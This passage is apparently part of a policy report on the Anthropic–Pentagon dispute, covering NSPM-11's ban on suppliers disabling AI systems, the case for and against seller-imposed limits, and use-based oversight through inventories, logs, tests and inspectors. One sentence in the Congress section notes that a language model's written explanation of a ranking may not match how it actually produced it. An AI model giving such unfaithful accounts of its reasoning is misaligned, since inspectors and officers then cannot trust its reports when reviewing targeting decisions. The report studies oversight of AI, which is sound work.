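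The ruling also increases how much money a developer could lose by enforcing a limit. Suppose a developer earns $200 million from the Pentagon directly and $2 billion from contractors that use its model in defence work. If it blocks a use, it loses $200 million if the Pentagon only cancels the contract, but could lose $2.2 billion if the Pentagon designates it. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures against it, including Hegseth's wider ban, would have cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

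A developer can reduce this danger by describing in the contract each block it will apply, so that the Pentagon cannot easily call one a surprise. The developer can also let the government adjust the filters, as Google reportedly agreed to do. This second option is safer for the company because the company gives up its ability to refuse.

### NSPM-11 and the off switch

President Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, directs defence and intelligence agencies to seek more than a promise not to interfere. Their contracts must include clauses that leave no company or adversary able to block an AI system's use, "disable or degrade" it, or "materially modify" it, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). As far as the law permits, agency heads must also end contracts with companies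 that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies.

Crowell & Moring interprets the termination order as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A single refusal might not qualify, because the memorandum requires a repeated pattern. The government would thus keep a broad right to drop its suppliers while removing their practical means of withdrawing quickly.

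The clause concerns what a company is able to do. Oddly, the installed copies of Claude that the Pentagon spent months removing seem to satisfy it, because Anthropic could not see them, change them or turn them off. OpenAI's cloud deployment looks much harder to reconcile with the clause, because a company can prevent some uses by tightening a filter overnight, and can disable everything if it runs the servers.

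The word "materially" may allow small changes to filters, and any supplier needs some access to repair security flaws. Officials could also let a company run the model on government-controlled servers, with a government employee approving each change. Otherwise, a strict reading would push the Pentagon to run copies on its own machines instead of using hosted services. The Pentagon would then lose some of the convenience of cloud contracts, and the developer could no longer monitor its model or update its safeguards.

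There is a strong military case for such a clause. Suppose a headquarters uses a model to sort 3,000 drone and radar reports an hour. The developer reads a news story about an air strike, decides that the army has broken its contract, and closes the account. Officers go back to reading the reports by hand and get through 200 an hour. The 2,800 they don't reach include a warning of incoming missiles and a note that families are sheltering beside a planned target. The developer might also be wrong about the strike, since it cannot see classified work and knows only what the news story reported.

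Thayer (2026) makes a broader argument for continuity in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He is a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and supported the government in the Washington case. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses, but he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

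A contract can protect an army against a sudden shutdown without binding its supplier indefinitely, and the case for continuity requires no more than that. It could forbid the developer to disable a running system but let the developer leave after six months' notice, the same period that Trump and Hegseth allowed for removing Claude. The September figures suggest that six months is slightly too short for the most difficult systems, so the contract might allow nine.

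The developer would still lose significant leverage under this arrangement. It often cannot see what the customer does, and a court would usually award it only money after a breach, so the threat to stop service at once may be all that makes the customer take its objections seriously during a dispute. With a notice period, the customer could continue the disputed use for months. That drawback is probably worth accepting for a system that helps to direct fire in a war, because an abrupt stop would cause immediate harm, partly to civilians. The case for a notice period is much weaker for a service that ranks a city's telephone calls, where a week's interruption would rarely put anyone in comparable danger. According to Crowell & Moring, NSPM-11 applies the same rule to both.

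A developer that cannot switch off its installed model can still decline to supply the next version. This takes effect slowly, because the installed copy works as well as before and falls behind only as competing models improve. The effect also depends on how many competing models are available. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model and would now use several. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either.

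## Who should set the limits, and on what

The Pentagon could replace Claude because other companies would sell it a model without Anthropic's two prohibitions. The prohibitions covered only Anthropic's product, so they no longer applied to work that moved to another company's model. Several people who disagree about much else in the dispute think somebody other than the seller should set the limits. They differ on who should set them and on whether sellers should have any say.

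### The argument against private limits

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Decisions about force and surveillance belong to governments that answer to the public.
2. A seller's usage policy does not answer to the public.
3. Sellers should therefore not restrict uses that the law allows.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the Pentagon's position bluntly in a January 2026 speech: "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars" (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*). Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes the position more calmly in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026). In his account, the Pentagon holds that obeying the law is the government's job, so a vendor does not need to build the law into its code.

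Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that she finds it worrying when companies make "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations". She meant both the guardrails a company puts on a state's military use and the targets its model recommends. On her view, a company that drops every restriction but supplies a model that proposes targets has still not left the decision to the state.

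Almost nobody in the dispute rejects the first premise, but it supports the Pentagon only to the extent that the government answers to the public, and much of this work is secret. The owners of the 600 phones in the earlier example, for instance, cannot complain to their representatives about a search they have never heard of. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told Hendrix that the military has few duties to report on its AI and even fewer to be open about it. Brianna Rosen, who directs an Oxford programme on cyber and technology policy, writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the two sides negotiated the safeguards in OpenAI's contract in a hurry, in private and without congressional oversight.

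People who cannot vote for the government that surveils them have no representatives in it to complain to. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank do not vote for the Israeli government whose intelligence unit stored their calls, so while that government may answer to its own citizens for the archive, it does not answer to most of the people recorded in it.

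The second premise is correct. Voters did not choose Anthropic's two prohibitions, and OpenAI and Google have dropped restrictions of their own without asking the public. Castro criticises the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic, but he agrees that a company's ethical commitments cannot replace public policy.

Still, public accountability matters most when somebody exercises power over others, and declining to sell a product is a weak form of power. Castro considers the original dispute a disagreement over procurement, in which the military decides what to buy and companies decide what to sell and on what conditions. His example is a group of companies that pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. An army that wants armed robots can look for another supplier. A company that could switch off a model in the middle of an operation would have much more power, and the second premise is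 a strong reason not to give it that power.

The conclusion also conflicts with how armed forces buy other equipment. Castro points out that contractors in fields such as aerospace and cybersecurity routinely impose safety standards, testing requirements and operating limits. If a manufacturer rates a transport aircraft for 20 tonnes, the limit reflects what it knows about its product, and nobody accuses it of vetoing military operations. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was similar, because the company thought Claude was not yet reliable enough. Even for this objection, the comparison supports a warning better than a ban, since an air force may load 23 tonnes in an emergency and accept the risk.

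The comparison does not support Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance, because Claude may be very good at finding patterns in location data. The company was judging what a government ought to do, so it had to argue instead that the law had not caught up with the technology.

### What "lawful" leaves open

Toh doubts that the disputed uses are lawful. He thinks large-scale AI analysis of Americans' personal data conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, though he acknowledges that neither the Supreme Court nor Congress has addressed the question directly. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Hendrix interviewed alongside him, said that an agency can legally buy data from brokers, combine it and analyse it. Because specialists disagree about what the law allows, a contract that permits every lawful use leaves much of that judgment to the agency's own lawyers.

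A shortage of staff used to limit surveillance as well. The security office in the earlier example bought three billion location records. One person reading a record every second, day and night, would need 95 years to finish. Databases shortened the work long ago, but somebody still had to write each search and interpret the results. An AI system can do both, so a practice that looked harmless when Congress last considered it may now reveal where millions of people sleep.

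A gap in the law is a reason for Congress to act, but it does not show that a software company should fill the gap. Castro concludes that "Democratic constraints on military AI belong in statute and doctrine". He argues that if the government can remove a guardrail by threatening a contract, everyone will treat guardrails as negotiable. Duffy agrees that Congress should protect personal data but points to Congress's long record of inaction. She also wonders how Anthropic would know that its software was helping with mass surveillance, since the software might sit inside licence-plate readers or commercial data brokers' systems.

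Rosen also thinks contracts are no substitute for public rules, and she emphasises how little the existing rules cover. The directive on autonomous weapons is internal policy, not statute. Software that only recommends targets is already used in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and she thinks neither law nor policy has properly addressed the harm it may do to civilians.

Jessica Tillipman is more concerned with who will manage the risk after sellers drop their restrictions. She argues in *Governance as a “Blocker”* that "any lawful use" language moves that responsibility to the government. The January memorandum that ordered this language also treats security authorisations, testing and contracting procedures as blockers that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. Retirements, buyouts and job cuts are reducing the procurement staff who would have to judge whether a waiver is safe. Tillipman says that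 the power to waive checks without matching capacity for oversight puts the integrity of procurement at risk.

The argument against private limits is strong when a company wants a say in particular operations, but weak when a company declines a sale or states what its model cannot do reliably. Where the argument holds, the government has to set limits itself, and those limits need not apply to a product.

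### Duties that begin with a use

Under a use-based rule, duties begin when an office uses software for one of a few listed purposes. One purpose might be nominating a target, which means adding a person, vehicle or building to a list from which officers choose what to attack. Another might be monitoring a person, which means selecting someone whose calls, messages or movements officials will keep following.

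The office would have to name a responsible official, record the legal basis, test the software on the task, keep a log and review the use after a fixed period. These duties would apply whether it used a purpose-built targeting program, a general language model or a spreadsheet with a scoring formula. A logistics office that translates repair manuals would have none of them.

Limits on how software is used have advantages over limits on products. Officials do not have to show that a summarising tool is dangerous before they regulate what an intelligence office does with it. Vendors also cannot avoid the rules by calling a score incidental, or by replacing a language model with an older statistical method. The White House budget office's rules on high-impact AI already work roughly this way for civilian agencies, but they exclude national security systems.

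A use-based rule depends on knowing how people use their software, which is harder than keeping a list of purchases. The rule needs an inventory of uses, logs that the buyer holds, a test for each use, and inspectors with security clearances.

### An inventory of uses

The ministry could describe its language model in two very different ways:

| | Inventory of products | Inventory of uses |
|---|---|---|
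| Entry | Language model in the office software agreement | Ranking intercepted calls by how likely the speakers are to be planning an attack |
| Responsible | IT department | A named officer in the intelligence directorate |
| Scale | 40,000 licences | 20,000 calls a day |
| Last check | Security accreditation | Test on intercepted calls |

Only the second description would lead a lawyer to ask a question. One product may need several such entries, though most staff uses of it won't need one.

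The Pentagon has had trouble listing its AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the department's early work on an inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the inventory left out classified activities and that the Pentagon had no overall plan for completing it. The Pentagon accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations. After a White House order in October 2023, it produced a roadmap with milestones and estimated completion dates. GAO then closed its recommendation to develop such a plan, though the roadmap alone did not complete the inventory.

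GAO's recommendation on who is responsible for what in AI work is still open. The Pentagon's AI office received its charter in November 2024, but the directive meant to define everyone's roles had still not appeared in August 2026. Officials then expected to finish it in April 2027, five years after GAO's report. The charter itself had been due in June 2022, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024). Officials in two departments told the inspectors that the lack of policy had caused confusion about what the AI office was supposed to do.

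The Pentagon also has trouble counting its AI workforce. GAO asked it to set a timetable for fully identifying these workers. The department planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but as of September 2025 it had given GAO no further information.

An inventory built from purchase records would miss some AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 acquisitions at four agencies, including the Pentagon. In some, companies had introduced AI even though the agency had no specific requirement for it.

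Inventories can also be delayed for reasons other than secrecy. The Small Business Administration, a civilian agency, published its first public list of AI uses in March 2026, two months after the deadline, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. A military inventory would have to be partly classified and would cover a much larger organisation. Covering only the uses on the short list would make it more manageable, because officials would not have to record routine uses such as travel paperwork.

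### Logs, tests and inspectors

A log for the ministry's ranking system would record each request, the answer, the model version, the legal basis and what the officer did next. The ministry should keep the log, because suppliers often cannot monitor use on a closed network and many customers would not want them to.

The log would need little storage. At 10 kilobytes of text per call, 20,000 calls a day would add up to 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on a small portable drive. But the log would become a second archive of private conversations. The ministry could reduce that problem by storing a reference number for each recording instead of the text, and deleting the number and the recording on the same date.

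An AI service has to be tested on the task it will be used for. A translation service that handles repair manuals well may do badly with a rural dialect on a noisy line. The directorate's ten linguists could test it by splitting 500 three-minute calls among themselves and comparing their own translations with the machine's. Listening would take 25 hours, or two and a half hours per linguist, plus the time to compare.

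The ranking needs a different test. If one call in 2,000 is about an attack, a random sample of 500 will probably contain none. The directorate would have to mix calls from past cases with ordinary ones and count how many of the past-case calls the model placed near the top. It should also check calls near the bottom of real lists, since nobody will otherwise hear them.

Governments can share some of this work. Goussac and Boulanin report that in November 2025 Britain's defence ministry began piloting the AI Model Arena, which evaluates models against the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A shared platform can rule out a poor model for everyone, but it cannot replace the directorate's test on its own calls.

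The United States already has inspectors who can examine secret uses. By law, the DoD Inspector General's staff have access to the people and materials they need. The office's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a check on whether the department had acted on five earlier reports, two of which are classified. One of the classified reports, from 2023, evaluated how defence intelligence agencies use human language technology, which includes transcription and translation. The other, from February 2026, evaluated how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven. The inspectors have therefore examined something close to the ministry's translation service, but the public cannot read their findings.

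### What a purchase contract can require

A contract can turn some of these needs into duties for the supplier. Goussac and Boulanin argue that it settles what the supplier must deliver and prove, who is responsible for particular failures, and which documents the supplier must share for a legal review. They want governments to publish their expectations in advance, including acceptable error rates and testing methods, so that companies can design products to meet them. The buyer could then have its own experts or a trusted outside evaluator test the supplier's claims.

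Anke Allenhöfer's proposal for the Lieber Institute would require governments to consider the law of war when they choose a supplier. Officials would break compliance down into criteria they can verify, and reject any product that failed. Traceability and auditability would earn a product extra points. For example, a ministry might award up to 40 points for price, 40 for performance and 20 for auditability. A cheaper product scores 36, 34 and 5, for a total of 75. A more expensive rival scores 32, 33 and 16, for a total of 81, and wins because inspectors can check its work more easily.

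Both proposals assume that the government knows it is buying military AI. The ministry never held a competition for its language model, and Goussac and Boulanin leave office functions out of their study. A general infrastructure contract could instead include duties that begin only when the customer registers a listed use of one of the services. The supplier would then have to:

- keep the tested version available until the customer has tested the next one
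- provide logs in a form that inspectors can search
- supply the documents that lawyers need for a review
- report known faults in the service

The supplier would have no veto and would need to know only which service and version were involved, not how they were used. Such terms could appear in the same contract as an "any lawful use" clause, because they restrict nothing that the law allows. The Pentagon planned something similar in 2022, when it called for standard contract language on independent testing and performance monitoring. In 2026, Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" as standard wording.

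A supplier could charge more for these duties or refuse them, and a small ministry might have to accept that. Allenhöfer expects companies to build such requirements into all their products if several large buyers adopt similar ones. That would require governments to learn from one another's contracts. Even within the US government, GAO found in April 2026 that the Pentagon and three other agencies were not routinely collecting lessons from their AI purchases, including which clauses had worked. All four agreed to start, but the recommendations remain open. Allenhöfer presents procurement as an interim measure until binding rules exist and a useful supplement afterwards.

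### Proposals in Congress

In the United States, binding rules are most likely to come through the annual defence authorisation act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. The draft uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive and is meant to make it more specific, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. An officer might still approve a target in ten seconds, but inspectors could later examine how the system chose that target. A general language model would have difficulty meeting the requirement to record its logic, because the explanation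 it writes for a ranking may not match how it produced the ranking.

The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to make sure systems work as expected in realistic conditions, although the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

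Most of the text comes from bills that Democrats introduced, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft.

| Proposal | Main point | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reed and Coons | Human judgement and responsibility in military AI | Introduced 8 June; basis of the Senate committee's text |
| Kelly and Subramanyam | Human authority over lethal force | Committee adopted substantial parts |
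| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | Accountable Pentagon use of AI, with a ban on AI for nuclear targeting | Introduced 2 June and sent to committee; targeting ban left out of the draft |
| Schiff; Slotkin | Separate bills on autonomous weapons and military AI | Committee did not use either as its base text |

*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) covers Senator Mark Kelly's provision on lethal force. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill is *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

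The committee's draft comes closer to a use-based rule for targeting than for surveillance. The Arms Control Association found it less specific about protecting people from domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' bills. The draft might therefore considerably limit an AI system that picks targets for drones, but have much less effect on one that ranks Americans' phones.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include robust guardrails (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

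In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interprets both versions as attempts by lawmakers to check the Pentagon's power over policy. By contrast, the previous year's bill, as drafted in 2025, would have weakened testing requirements and reduced the cost data that contractors disclose, according to Gledhill in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*. Congress did add a requirement to report any waiver of the Pentagon's safeguards for autonomous weapons, including the reasons for it and its duration. Toh called that "the bare minimum" because it leaves the safeguards themselves to the department.

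### The translation service and the office assistant

A use-based rule is easier to apply to the ministry's translation service. The logistics office can translate repair manuals without registering. The intelligence directorate must register as soon as it uses the service to decide whose calls to follow, and it registers the whole process, from recording to ranked list, as one use. Translation is an ordinary office function, but that does not exempt the directorate, because the duty arises from monitoring people.

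Some cases will be borderline. An aid office that notices a threat while translating a refugee's letter should be able to warn the police without first filling in an inventory entry. If it starts using the service to check every letter for threats, it is monitoring the writers and should register.

The office assistant is a harder case because its use can change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, an officer asks it which speakers in forty translated calls sound hostile. The answer is useful, so he asks again the next day. Within a month, his unit is using the assistant's list to choose whom to follow. He may never have heard of the inventory, and nothing was bought or installed that would have prompted someone to remind him of it.

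The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found that the department had given clinical staff at its hospitals general chat tools, including Microsoft's Copilot Chat, without proper oversight, according to a report covered by FedScoop. This created risks for patients and limited the department's ability to monitor errors. Inspectors discovered the problem only after staff were already using the tools.

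The ministry has one advantage over a cloud provider, which is that it can read its own logs. Suppose 200 officers each send the assistant 50 requests a day, and 40 of those 10,000 requests are to rank suspects. A reviewer who reads 100 random requests a day has a 33% chance of finding at least one of the 40 on any given day, and a 98% chance of finding one within ten working days. At two minutes per request, she needs less than three and a half hours a day. She knows which office sent each request and can ask the officer about it. She would probably miss someone who did this only once, but the rule is mainly meant to prevent repeated use.

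### When the buyer checks itself

One objection is that the government would be policing itself. The directorate would write its own inventory entry, run its own test and keep its own log. It could hide a use by leaving it out of the inventory.

Part of the answer is to divide these jobs, so that the directorate registers the use, a separate office checks the test, and an inspector general reads the logs. In the United States, though, the president can remove an inspector general, as President Trump did with the Pentagon's in January 2025. An outside record, such as the supplier's usage figures, would therefore help, because a legislative committee could compare it with the inventory.

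Inspectors can usually only recommend changes, and the Pentagon can agree with a recommendation and still take five years to act on it. Congress could discourage delay by having approval for each listed use expire after a year. The directorate would then have to stop ranking calls unless it had passed a new test and an inspector had seen its logs. Urgent operations would need an exception, and the committee should receive a report each time someone uses it.

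The objection applies to private limits as well. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so its prohibitions depended on the Pentagon's honesty. A use-based rule also depends on the government, but on several parts of it, some of which have the clearances and legal authority to check how the AI is used.

Domestic oversight does little for people under surveillance when the institutions responsible for it approve of the surveillance. No Israeli court or parliamentary committee is publicly known to have restricted Unit 8200's archive of Palestinian calls, but Microsoft did restrict it. Although nobody elected the seller, its limits are easiest to defend in such cases, because the people in the archive have no vote and no inspector to represent them.
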